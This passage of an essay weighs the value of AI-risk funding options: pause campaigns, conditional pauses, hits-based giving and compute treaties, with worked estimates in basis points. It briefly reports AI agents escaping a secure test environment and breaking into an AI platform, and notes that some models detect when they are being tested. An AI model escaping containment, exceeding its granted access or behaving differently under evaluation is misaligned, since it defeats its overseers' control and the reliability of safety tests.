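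Suppose the campaign, even if it fails, raises the chance of a later law on tracking chips from 30% to 32%. If that law would lower the risk of catastrophe by 20 basis points (0.2 percentage points), this adds 0.4 basis points to the campaign's value. Suppose the campaign also makes officials warier of other safety groups, which lowers the chance of an equally valuable testing law from 40% to 37% and subtracts 0.6 basis points. The campaign's net value then falls from 2.4 basis points to 2.2, still slightly above the alternative's 2.0. But if the funder had already included the chip law among the partial successes, adding the 0.4 would count it twice.

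It is also a mistake to count greater awareness, greater support and the resulting law as separate benefits, because awareness and support affect the risk only through the law. The safest method is to list each final outcome once and estimate how the whole campaign, including its signals, changes that outcome's probability. Each estimate needs evidence. For example, a funder who assumes that demanding a halt makes milder laws more likely has to explain why the radical aims in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues had no such effect.

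### Predictions that can fail

Campaigners can excuse any result by saying they raised awareness, even if their bill fails or support for it falls. But people can hear of a campaign without learning what it wants. In a small survey by Berglund and colleagues in July 2023, 83% of 250 people had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people, or 7%, could describe its demand reasonably accurately.

Campaigners don't always have better measures to hand. A volunteer quoted in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* says that the metrics are vaguer than those in an ordinary job and that the group is still setting up ways to track its work. That is understandable in a new group, but a funder who wants to count a signal as a benefit should first write down who will change, how, and by when. For the hypothetical campaign, the predictions might look like this:

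| Audience | Predicted change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Support for the agreement rises 5 points more in trial districts than in similar districts | June 2028 |
| Legislators | Ten members who have never backed limits on AI co-sponsor a bill | December 2027 |
| Rival states | A rival government sends officials to a technical meeting on inspections | December 2028 |
| Researchers | At least half of 100 researchers chosen in advance call the campaign's claims accurate | June 2027 |

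The predicted change must also be large enough to detect. The difference between two separate polls of 1,000 people has a margin of error of more than 4 points, so the polls could easily miss a rise of 2.6 points like the one for Friends of the Earth. For an 80% chance of detecting it, each poll would need about 5,800 people. Surveying the same people twice usually requires fewer. Continuous polling can help separate a campaign's effect from an existing trend, but it also needs large samples. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a survey of 11 Americans a day, which would take about three months to reach 1,000.

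If the date passes without the predicted change, the funder should remove that benefit from the calculation, however much press coverage the campaign received.

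## Comparing a long shot with the best alternative

In the worked example, the best other use of the $20 million had a value of 2.0 basis points but was not specified. To identify it, the funder has to ask which resources the campaign would use up. Money can fund almost any project, but a specialist's time is useful on only some, and a legislator may have room for only one AI bill in a session.

### Finding the real alternative

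The relevant alternative is what people would otherwise do, which may be much less valuable than the best option anyone can imagine. The lawyer considering leaving her firm to help draft a treaty would probably otherwise stay and give away part of her salary, so she should compare her drafting with those donations. She should also ask who would draft the treaty without her. If an equally good lawyer has a 70% chance of taking the job in her place, her expected effect on the treaty is only 30% of what it seems. She can also count any good the other lawyer does elsewhere because she took the job.

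A mathematician considering a moonshot alignment agenda has skills that are scarce in research and of little use in lobbying, so her alternative is probably a more modest research project, such as better monitoring of the next generation of AI systems. If she would otherwise stay in pure mathematics, the moonshot takes nothing from other safety work. Similarly, pause campaigns may divert donations from alignment research, but volunteers who would never have done research are no loss to it.

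A donor has the widest choice, because the same money can pay for a lobbyist, a laboratory or malaria nets. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) tentatively assumes that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already invested. Then a problem a quarter as large as another but with a twentieth of the funding offers five times as much value per extra dollar. This assumption favours neglected long shots, but the comparison only works if both problems are equally easy to solve with money.

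The value of a gift also depends on what other funders would do. If another funder would have paid for the campaign anyway, the gift in effect funds whatever that funder does with the money saved. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* warns that this can lead to a game of chicken, in which each funder waits for the other to pay for a project they both like.

Political attention has no price, so it is easy to leave out of the comparison. Suppose a senator who would have sponsored a testing law agrees to sponsor the campaign's bill instead. If the senator's support would have raised the testing law's chance of passing by 30 percentage points, and the law would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 basis points, the switch gives up 3.0 basis points of expected risk reduction. That is more than the 2.4 expected from the whole campaign. There is no such loss if the senator can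 sponsor both bills, or had no interest in AI before the campaign.

### What a basis point costs

Several people have estimated how much a funder should pay to lower existential risk by one basis point. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* collects some of these estimates and adds others. It was posted in July 2026 but written years earlier, so it reflects the funding and staffing of that earlier time.

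| Estimate | Cost per basis point | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious target | $5.4 million ($1.5 million to $13.2 million) | All the money available for reducing existential risk, divided by the total risk |
| Technical AI safety research | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | The field's total cost, divided by a guess at the risk it has removed |
| Answer to a 2021 forum question | $100 million to $1 billion | One person's gut feeling about available grants |
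| Upper limit | About $3 billion ($400 million to $23 billion) | The largest effort humanity could plausibly mount |
| Another answer to the forum question | $3.5 billion | The cost of saving the same number of living people by other means |
| Figure from Open Philanthropy | $20 billion | The price at which the work would still beat global health spending |

The highest figure is about 3,700 times the lowest, partly because some figures estimate what a basis point is worth and others estimate what it costs. The essay's author illustrates the difference with headphones, which he values at $6,000 or more but can buy for under $500. Similarly, $20 billion may be a fair estimate of what a basis point is worth compared with global health work, but a funder who can buy one for $10 million should not pay $20 billion. To choose between two projects that reduce existential risk, the funder needs to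 know the price of the best one available.

The estimate for technical research comes closest to that price, but it is extremely uncertain. It assumes that the field has removed between 0.01 and 2 percentage points of risk and employs between 300 and 10,000 people. The median cost in the model is about $27 million per basis point, but the mean is about $94 billion because the field achieves almost nothing in a few cases. A funder with a fixed budget should instead average the risk removed per million dollars. The mean is then 0.136 basis points per million, or 2.7 for $20 million, compared with the campaign's 2.4. The median is only 0.037, or 0.7 for $20 million. The mean is the correct measure for expected value, but here it depends heavily on a few very favourable cases.

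Even these figures assume that the next dollar does as much as the average past dollar. They also assume that the field has done more good than harm, which the essay questions.

Simple mistakes can matter as much as deep uncertainty. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) estimated the value of a career in the field using a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe, which it attributed to a forecasting group. A member of the group pointed out that the group's published figure was 25%, about 33 times as high. The list of thresholds contains a similar mistake. It says that spending $8 billion to $20 billion to cut risk by 0.6% costs $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. If the 0.6% means percentage points, the cost is $133 million to $333 million per basis point.

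Published estimates can therefore raise doubts about a project that costs many billions of dollars per basis point, but they can't show whether the campaign, at $8.3 million, is a better use of money than its alternative, at $10 million. To compare those two, the funder should estimate both with the same method and assumptions. An error in a shared assumption, such as the total risk from AI, then affects both results and partly cancels out.

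### Ten long shots at once

Funding several long shots raises the chance that at least one will succeed, provided they fail for different reasons. Ten independent efforts with a 2% chance each have an 18% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

Now suppose all ten need the same political opening, such as a US president who wants an agreement on AI. The opening has a 10% chance of occurring. If it occurs, each effort has a 20% chance of success; otherwise all ten fail. Each effort still has a 2% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success is now only about 9% (0.1 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰)).

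Both portfolios have an expected 0.2 successes, so which one is better depends on how the successes combine. If any one success would be enough, the independent efforts are about twice as likely to succeed. If each success adds the same value, the two portfolios are equally good. If at least two efforts must succeed, for example because a treaty needs both an agreed text and a working inspection system, the portfolio with the shared opening is better. Its chance of two or more successes is 6.2%, compared with 1.6% for the independent efforts, because its successes tend to occur together.

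When one success is enough, the shared opening also affects what the funder should add next. An eleventh effort that needs the same opening raises the chance of at least one success by only 0.2 percentage points, while an independent effort with the same 2% chance raises it by 1.8 points. Raising the chance of the opening itself from 10% to 11% adds 0.9 points.

Pause campaigns and compute treaties will often need the same political opening, even if different organisations run them and they look like separate bets. A moonshot alignment agenda depends less on politics, unless it needs the time that a pause would provide. A funder can look for this kind of overlap by listing what each project needs to succeed and counting how often the same condition appears.

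A small donor doesn't have to build a balanced portfolio alone, because the risk of catastrophe depends on the mix of everyone's efforts. If most of the field's money already goes to work that will succeed only if US policymakers change their minds, the donor can put a whole gift into work that doesn't require that.

### Funders who expect most grants to fail

Hits-based giving means funding many projects that will probably fail, in the hope that a few large successes will make up for the failures. For a project with a 2% chance of success to be worth funding, success must be at least 50 times as valuable as the certain result the same money could buy.

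In a 2016 essay, Open Philanthropy defended funding long shots by pointing to past successes. The Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research helped start the Green Revolution, which people credit with saving a billion lives, and Katharine McCormick paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. The essay also argued that philanthropists can take such risks because they don't answer to voters or shareholders. Coefficient Giving, as the funder is now called, also cites successes of its own. It backed David Baker's work on protein design, which other funders were reluctant to support, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

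These examples may have been chosen because they succeeded. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this possible survivorship bias but said that the examples don't come from a huge pool of philanthropists. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't establish the success rate. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study to measure it and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out.

Such a study would need many grants. If each grant has a 2% chance of success, there is a 36% chance that 50 independent grants will produce no successes. A funder with no successes after 50 grants could therefore have a sound strategy or a hopeless one. The funder would need 114 grants to have a 90% chance of at least one success. The problem is worse for existential risk, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that a grant prevented. A venture capitalist eventually sees which companies make money,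 but an AI safety funder may see only that a law passed, without knowing whether it lowered the risk.

Hits-based giving also weakens some ordinary protections against bad judgement. In 2016 Open Philanthropy said it did not require strong evidence or expert agreement, because either requirement would rule out some of the best opportunities. It also accepted that its staff would sometimes be friends with the people they funded. It said it would disclose such ties and seek out opposing views, but it is still hard for an outsider to tell a bold grant from a favour.

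Coefficient Giving has adopted some partial remedies. It asks for clear goals, declines projects if it isn't sure what success would look like, and has its staff forecast the odds of success and track the results. Forecasts about intermediate steps, such as whether a bill will get a hearing, can show within a year or two whether the staff are too optimistic, but not whether the hearing mattered.

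### Playing to your outs

In the card game Magic: The Gathering, an out is a card that would let a losing player win. A player who is far behind may do best to assume that the card will come and prepare for it, because every other strategy loses anyway. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* recommends this attitude to people who think humanity will probably not survive advanced AI. The essay replied to Yudkowsky, who suggested in April 2022 that such people should aim to help humanity "die with dignity".

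Yudkowsky used "dignity" to mean raising the logarithm of the odds of survival. On this scale, raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% counts about as much as raising it from 33% to 50%, since both roughly double the odds. That may help people keep working when the odds are terrible, but it is a poor way to compare grants, because the second improvement removes about 17 times as much risk.

Yudkowsky also warned against planning around "comfortable improbabilities", unlikely assumptions that make a plan seem workable. Suppose a plan works only if the United States and China agree to slow down, inspectors learn to monitor data centres reliably, and researchers use the extra time to solve alignment. If each has a 30% chance given the ones before it, the plan has a 2.7% chance. But someone who accepts the assumptions one at a time may still feel that the odds are about 30%. A commenter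 on the essay recalled Yudkowsky saying that a person can make such an assumption about once before it becomes a bad idea.

The essay agrees with the warning but separates convenient assumptions from things that have to go right for humanity to survive. If every successful path requires reliable inspections, it makes sense to work on inspections even when the other steps look unlikely. The distinction is useful, but it requires confidence that no other path exists. Other commenters replied that people working on AI can't list all their outs the way a card player often can. Someone who believes that only one plan can succeed may also accept serious side effects and ruin better plans that other people would have found.

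Multiplying probabilities can also mislead in the opposite direction, because a critic can make almost any plan look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps and ignoring other ways to complete each one. If each of the three steps had a second, independent way to succeed, also with a 30% chance, each step's chance of success would rise to 51% and the plan's to about 13%.

### Which future to plan for

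Much work on AI risk is valuable only if governments care enough to act on it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, presents a plan for a world with strong political will. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls this "a recommendation, not a prediction". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers think people can slow superintelligence down until the world is ready, but not prevent it altogether. In the interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo calls the plan the least bad one he knows of.

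*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* recommends preparing for several futures. It notes that Google's April 2025 safety plan depends on at least eight conditions. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, all eight would hold only 17% of the time. The essay argues for a set of actions that rely on different conditions, so that one can work when another fails. Three independent approaches with a 50% chance each would have an 88% chance of at least one success.

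The essay's best example of a broad plan is a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, which covers four futures. In one, states build the ability to switch off dangerous AI and then agree to a halt. In the others, the United States races to control AI through a national project, governments regulate lightly, or states hold each other back through sabotage. Barnett and Scher prefer the halt, which shows that people can plan for several futures without treating them as equally good.

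A funder choosing between projects should consider both how likely each future is and how much each project would achieve in it. The table compares three hypothetical projects that cost the same. The values are reductions in existential risk, in basis points.

| Project | Strong political will (10% likely) | Moderate will (30%) | Little will (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a treaty | 20 | 1 | 0 | 2.3 |
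| Develop equipment to monitor chips | 8 | 4 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Research ways to control current AI systems | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.9 |

The monitoring equipment comes out ahead because it is of some use in every future, even though it isn't the best project if political will is strong or weak. But its lead is small, and drafting the treaty would be better if the chance of strong political will rose above about 12% and the ratio between the other two futures' chances stayed the same.

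Concentrating on one future has other advantages. Some projects achieve nothing below a certain size. If an inspection laboratory costs $15 million, a funder who splits $20 million equally among four futures can't build it. Working out one plan in detail can also expose problems that wouldn't show up in brief sketches of four. And if most people are already preparing for a future with little political will, the next person may achieve more by preparing for an unlikely agreement. Individuals can specialise while the field as a whole covers several futures, but someone has to keep track of which futures nobody is covering.

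### Paying to find out

A funder can spend part of the $20 million on the campaign before deciding where the rest should go. Suppose, as before, that the campaign has a 10% chance of adding 3 percentage points to the agreement's chance and otherwise has no effect on it, with partial success and backfire cancelling out. If the campaign works, it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 24 basis points, so its average value is 2.4 basis points. Suppose also that the first $1 million would show whether the campaign will work, and that the funder could then move the other $19 million to the alternative, where it would be worth 1.9 basis points.

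The funder would then continue 10% of the time, gaining 24 basis points, and switch 90% of the time, gaining 1.9. The average gain is 4.1 basis points, far more than the 2.4 from committing all the money at the start. Real tests are less reliable. If the first stage looked promising for 80% of campaigns that would work and 20% of those that wouldn't, the funder would abandon one in five good campaigns, but the average gain would be 3.3, still well above 2.4.

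A first stage has this value only if its result could change the decision, so it should test the most doubtful condition that is easy to check. For the campaign, that might be whether any undecided government would discuss inspections. For a moonshot alignment agenda, it might be whether the central idea works on a small model. Counting events, reports or new staff would be a poor test, because a hopeless campaign can produce all of these.

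Like the warning signs of backfire, the stopping rule should be written down before the first stage begins. In the example, continuing is worthwhile only if the campaign has more than about an 8% chance of working, since 8% of 24 basis points is roughly what the remaining $19 million would achieve elsewhere. A promising result from the imperfect test raises that chance from 10% to 31%, and a poor result lowers it to 3%. The rule is therefore to continue after a promising result and stop after a poor one, regardless of the $1 million already spent.

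This kind of rule needs care when an effort depends on a rare political opening. If the opening has a 10% chance of coming within a decade, there is about a 97% chance that it won't come in the first three years. Its absence after three years is therefore almost no evidence against the effort, and a rule that stopped work because of it would end nearly every such project. The funder can instead set deadlines for preparations that don't need the opening, such as having government lawyers review a draft treaty or testing monitoring equipment in a working data centre. If the group meets those deadlines, it may make sense to cut its budget to the cost of keeping the draft and equipment up to date until an opening comes.

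## Judging pause campaigns

Campaigners have been asking AI companies and governments to stop building more capable systems since 2023. No government has ordered a general halt, but by the autumn of 2026 the heads of the largest American developers were calling for a slower pace, and two members of Congress had introduced a bill that would impose a pause. To judge a new pause campaign, a funder needs to know how much these events changed the odds of a pause and how much of that change campaigners caused.

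### From an open letter to a bill

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. No leading developer paused, and one signatory, Elon Musk, launched his own AI company that July. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in May 2023, campaigns for an international pause. In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. Its signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

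In 2026 similar calls came from inside the companies. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, Anthropic called in early June for developers to slow or suspend their work, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said in late July that they might have to slow down voluntarily. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, which is less than asking for a pause. In August OpenAI said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood that month to a caution flag in motor racing, but noted that no formal agreement existed.

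Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September made slowing AI development a national issue. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes three levels of international agreement that he proposed. The most feasible would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require countries to test models before release, and the hardest would set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly endorsed a slower pace, but not an outright pause. Amodei rejects a pause, so campaigners can't count his essay as support for one.

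President Trump opposed the idea the next day. He told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears of things that won't happen, though he also said the government could add guardrails. His term runs until January 2029, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. A federal pause before then would probably require him to change his mind.

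A lawsuit soon threatened the voluntary route as well. On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They argue that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down together, which makes paid subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down alone or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The lawsuit therefore puts the companies' joint slowdown at risk, but a pause imposed by Congress would survive even if the subscribers won. Amodei had anticipated this risk by asking the government to enable talks between laboratories. In November most of the antitrust experts who answered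 a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill that comes closest to what campaigners want. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process, and prison terms of up to 20 years. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

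The bill also defines superintelligence very broadly, as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Reason magazine argued in November that this definition would criminalise today's AI, and reported that Casar now saw a narrower ban on self-improving AI as a priority for the next Congress. A narrower bill would be a partial success for campaigners and would probably have a better chance of passing.

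| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Six-month pause on training beyond GPT-4 | No leading developer adopted it |
| Federal security review before release | Began in August, but companies can decline |
| Pauses in training at OpenAI | OpenAI announced a second one in late September |
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic committed to it, and OpenAI said it would follow |
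| International limit on self-improving AI | A proposal only |
| Sanders–Casar bill | In Congress, not law |

The pauses at OpenAI were real but limited in scope. Fortune reported that the second followed another escape by the company's AI agents from a secure test environment. OpenAI then released a new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The September calls therefore didn't stop the frontier from advancing, though the model might have come out sooner if nobody had slowed down.

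Dated forecasts of a pause are hard to score because they usually use words instead of numbers. In March 2026 Carlsmith thought it "decently likely" that governments would adopt domestic AI rules with real force, but was unsure whether they would be strong enough to work. He called more thorough restraint "a live possibility". Six months later, the companies had changed their positions more than most people would have guessed, but the president had not changed his at all. The odds of some binding US rule in the next five years have therefore probably risen more than the odds of a worldwide halt.

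### What campaigners can take credit for

At least five causes could explain the change in 2026: advocacy, the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face, a researcher's public resignation, rising AI capabilities, and the companies' own interests. These causes overlap, and the order of events rules out only the simplest explanations.

Anthropic's call in June came before the break-in, so the break-in can't have started the shift, though it may have made the September call more persuasive. Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. On 8 September, after the break-in, Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Amodei's essay appeared four days later. Berkowitz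 (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, thought the essay wasn't necessarily a direct response to the resignation, though it arrived during a surge of public and congressional anger.

Rising capabilities could have caused all of this. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* worried that companies might be close to automating AI research. More capable agents also made the break-in possible, and Coxon's warning was about self-improving systems. If capabilities are the main cause, much of the shift would have happened without any campaign.

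Company interest is harder to rule out. After the essay, Anthropic's head of public policy called for blocking sales of the most advanced chips to China and requiring testing of the most advanced models. Both measures could hurt Anthropic's competitors. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Musk, who endorsed the essay, sells Anthropic data centre capacity. But giving outsiders office passes and company laptops has downsides for Anthropic, and OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. A sincere company or a self-interested one could have made these moves, so they are weak evidence of either motive.

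There is little direct evidence that advocacy has worked. Some organisers credit their protests with drawing conditional promises to pause from the companies, but the main evidence they give publicly is that the promises came after the protests. The best evidence of influence is the Sanders–Casar bill, whose central demand closely resembles the October 2025 statement. Campaigners may also have influenced the employees who signed the July statement, years before it was written, which would be valuable but very hard to detect.

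Better evidence could separate the causes:

- **The resignation.** Dated drafts of Amodei's essay would show whether he had begun it before 8 September. The antitrust suit might bring such documents to light if it gets far enough.
- **Company interest.** A company that mainly wants to hold back its rivals would support rules that bind them, resist rules that bind itself, and keep its own spending on training unchanged.
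- **The break-in.** If fear of another incident drove the shift, support for a slowdown should fade during quiet months and return after each new failure.
- **Capabilities.** If progress itself drove the shift, support should follow results on automated research, even in months without incidents.
- **Advocacy.** Legislators whom campaigners have met should move earlier than similar legislators they haven't met. A campaign could choose at random which offices to visit first, which would make the comparison fair.

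Only the last of these is within a campaign's power to arrange, and it would measure influence on legislators rather than on chief executives.

### How much a year of delay is worth

Even a campaign that is solely responsible for a pause achieves little if the pause does little good. Other existential risks are about 0.1% a year, so a year's delay must lower the risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points to improve humanity's long-term prospects.

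People alive today have more to lose from waiting, because safe superintelligence might cure the diseases that would otherwise kill them. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so the average person's annual risk of death is about 0.75%. Carlsmith therefore puts the threshold somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points per year, depending on whose interests count.

The exact threshold also depends on the risk from AI, because a person who dies while waiting loses only what a successful launch would have given them:

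Smallest worthwhile reduction per year ≈ background risk per year × (1 − risk from AI)

If the risk from AI is 20%, a year's delay must lower it by about 0.6 percentage points to benefit people alive today, or by 0.08 points to benefit humanity's long-term prospects. If the risk is 50%, the thresholds fall to about 0.4 and 0.05 points.

How long to wait depends mostly on how fast safety improves. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and research removes a twentieth of what remains each year. The first year removes 1 percentage point and the second removes 0.95. Waiting is then worthwhile for about 46 years if the background risk is 0.1% a year, but for only about nine years if it is 0.75%.

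Carlsmith criticises advocates who would pause over a 1% risk without asking how fast it is falling, or who would lift a pause only after near-total consensus or a formal proof of safety. The October 2025 statement is open to this criticism because it calls for broad scientific consensus. If the remaining risk were 1% and falling by a twentieth each year, another year of pausing would reduce it by only 0.05 percentage points, less than the background risk of 0.1%.

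### Bostrom's case for a short delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that only short delays benefit people now alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Without it, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at once therefore increases expected lifespan as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because even a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, more than the 40 people would otherwise have. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the cutoff falls to 33%.

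That comparison considers only launching now or never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting for safer systems, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is better to launch early if safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low, or very slow, because waiting reduces the risk very little. But if the risk is very high and barely falls, the best choice in his model is never to launch.

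Bostrom also argues that the timing of a pause matters. Once a system capable of superintelligence exists, researchers can study it directly and use it in their work, so he expects safety to improve fastest in the first weeks and months after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. This argues against most existing pause campaigns, which want to stop earlier, but it supports preparing for a later pause.

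Bostrom's timing model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. It converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5% risk of death each year. At that rate, the AI risk in the example above would fall too slowly to justify any wait. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to less than 0.8% of the world's population a year. The average risk of death for people now alive will rise as they age, so the model gets their total lifespan about right but places too many of the deaths in the next few years. A more realistic death rate would lengthen the model's recommended short delays.

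The main objection to Bostrom's model is that it ignores future generations, which Carlsmith calls a "morally glaring omission" when the choice might prevent them from existing. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom also leaves out what living people want. He thinks most people would refuse to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, and he argues that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. The simple version of the model also has the ugly implication that killing 97% of people for certain would be acceptable if the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years, since the average lifespan would be the same.

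In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that any overall judgement about the best timing would have to include other important factors. Governments also rarely give much weight to people who don't exist yet, so his narrower question is closer to ordinary politics than his critics' question. For a funder, the dispute matters most when delay lowers the risk from AI by 0.1 to 0.75 points a year. Above that range, both sides can support at least a short delay.

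### Three goals for a campaign

A campaign could demand an immediate global pause, a conditional pause, or preparations for a later one.

An immediate global pause would buy the most time if it worked. Its supporters point out that governments can't stop an industry overnight, so waiting for clear danger may mean stopping too late. They add that a first pause would create institutions and experience that make a second one easier. But if nothing alarming turned up during an early pause, people might conclude that it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. An immediate pause also needs rival states to agree before most of them see an emergency.

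A conditional pause takes effect when a system reaches a stated level of danger in tests, and ends when its developer shows that the danger is under control. Nobody has to give up anything until a system fails a test, which should make the pause easier to pass. It also leaves researchers with more capable systems to study. The weak point is the tests. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe passes each test 80% of the time, and one with a 10% chance passes 90% of the time. If the risks stayed the same between tests, the safer system would be less than twice as likely as the other to pass five in a row. Such tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably separate a fairly dangerous one from a safer one. Some models can also already tell when someone is testing them, which makes real tests less reliable still.

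*Pacing the Frontier* aims to prepare the means to pause, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes". These would include ways to monitor training, legal powers that governments could activate quickly, and agreed safety standards for resuming work. Preparation provokes less opposition than a pause because it commits nobody to stopping. However, it lowers risk only if someone later uses the tools, and a government could use the same powers badly.

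The table compares the three for a hypothetical funder with $20 million who puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 20%. The figures are illustrative judgements. The estimate for the tools is based on a 10% chance that governments will try to pause, a 20-percentage-point increase in the chance that the attempt works if the tools exist, and a 6-point reduction in risk if it does. Multiplying these gives an expected reduction in risk of 0.12 percentage points.

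| Goal | Chance by the end of 2031 | Added by $20 million | Risk removed | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate global pause | 1% | 0.05 points | 6 points | 0.3 basis points |
| Conditional pause in US law | 10% | 0.5 points | 2.9 points | 1.5 basis points |
| Tools for a later pause | 35% | 10 points | 0.12 points | 1.2 basis points |

The conditional pause and the tools have similar estimated benefits, but the tools would probably do better once the funder allowed for backfire, because they provoke fewer opponents. To match the conditional pause, the immediate global pause would have to remove 29 percentage points of risk, which is more than the total risk of 20% in this example. But someone who puts the risk at 90% and expects every milder measure to fail can consistently believe that it would remove that much. Much of the disagreement between supporters of a halt and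 those of conditional rules comes from this difference in beliefs about AI risk, and better political forecasts wouldn't resolve it.

### A worked estimate

The 0.5 points in the middle row are the product of three guesses. The funder sees a 10% chance of a conditional pause in US law by the end of 2031, almost three years after President Trump's term ends. It attributes a fifth of that chance to campaigners, so without them it would be 8%. It also assumes that the $20 million pays for a quarter of what they achieve.

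The funder also expects the law to delay dangerous systems by one year. A US law doesn't bind developers elsewhere, so it can't delay these systems by much more than the American lead. The one-year delay would lower the risk from AI by 3 percentage points but expose humanity to 0.1 points of other existential risk, for a net reduction of 2.9 points. Raising the chance of the law by 0.5 points would then reduce existential risk by about 1.5 basis points.

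Partial success and backfire have the same values as in the earlier $20 million campaign. A 10% chance of a weaker law adds 1.0 basis point, and a 5% chance of backfire subtracts 1.0. The net result is 1.5 basis points, below the 2.0 from the best other use of the money. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Central value | Range | Net result (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the law by the end of 2031 | 10% | 3% to 20% | 0.4 to 2.9 |
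| Campaigners' share of that chance | 20% | 1% to 50% | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Share of their effect that $20 million buys | 25% | 10% to 40% | 0.6 to 2.3 |
| Length of the delay | 1 year | 3 months to 2 years | 0.4 to 2.9 |
| Fall in AI risk per year of delay | 3 points | 0.5 to 6 points | 0.2 to 3.0 |
| Chance of backfire | 5% | 1% to 15% | 2.3 to −0.6 |

A funder who counts only people now alive should subtract 0.75 points for the year's delay instead of 0.1, which lowers the net result to 1.1 basis points. If the delay lowered the risk from AI by only 0.5 points, the law would do these people more harm than good, so raising its chances would be a mistake.

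The result depends most on how much of the law's chance of passing is due to the campaigners, and the events of 2026 are compatible with almost any value in the range for that share. The campaign matches the alternative only if the share is at least 28%. If incidents and rising capabilities account for nearly all of the law's chance and the campaigners' share is 5%, the campaign is worth 0.4 basis points, even though the law is still 10% likely to pass. A funder could therefore pay first for a trial that randomises which legislative offices campaigners visit, and commit the rest of the $20 million only if those offices move further towards supporting the law than the others.

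## Judging compute treaties

If only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. If China paused too but nobody else did, they expect the next country to catch up in a couple of years. They therefore drafted a treaty led by the United States and China, which the rest of the world would join or obey. They all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, and don't expect companies to solve alignment before building superintelligence.

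### What the draft contains

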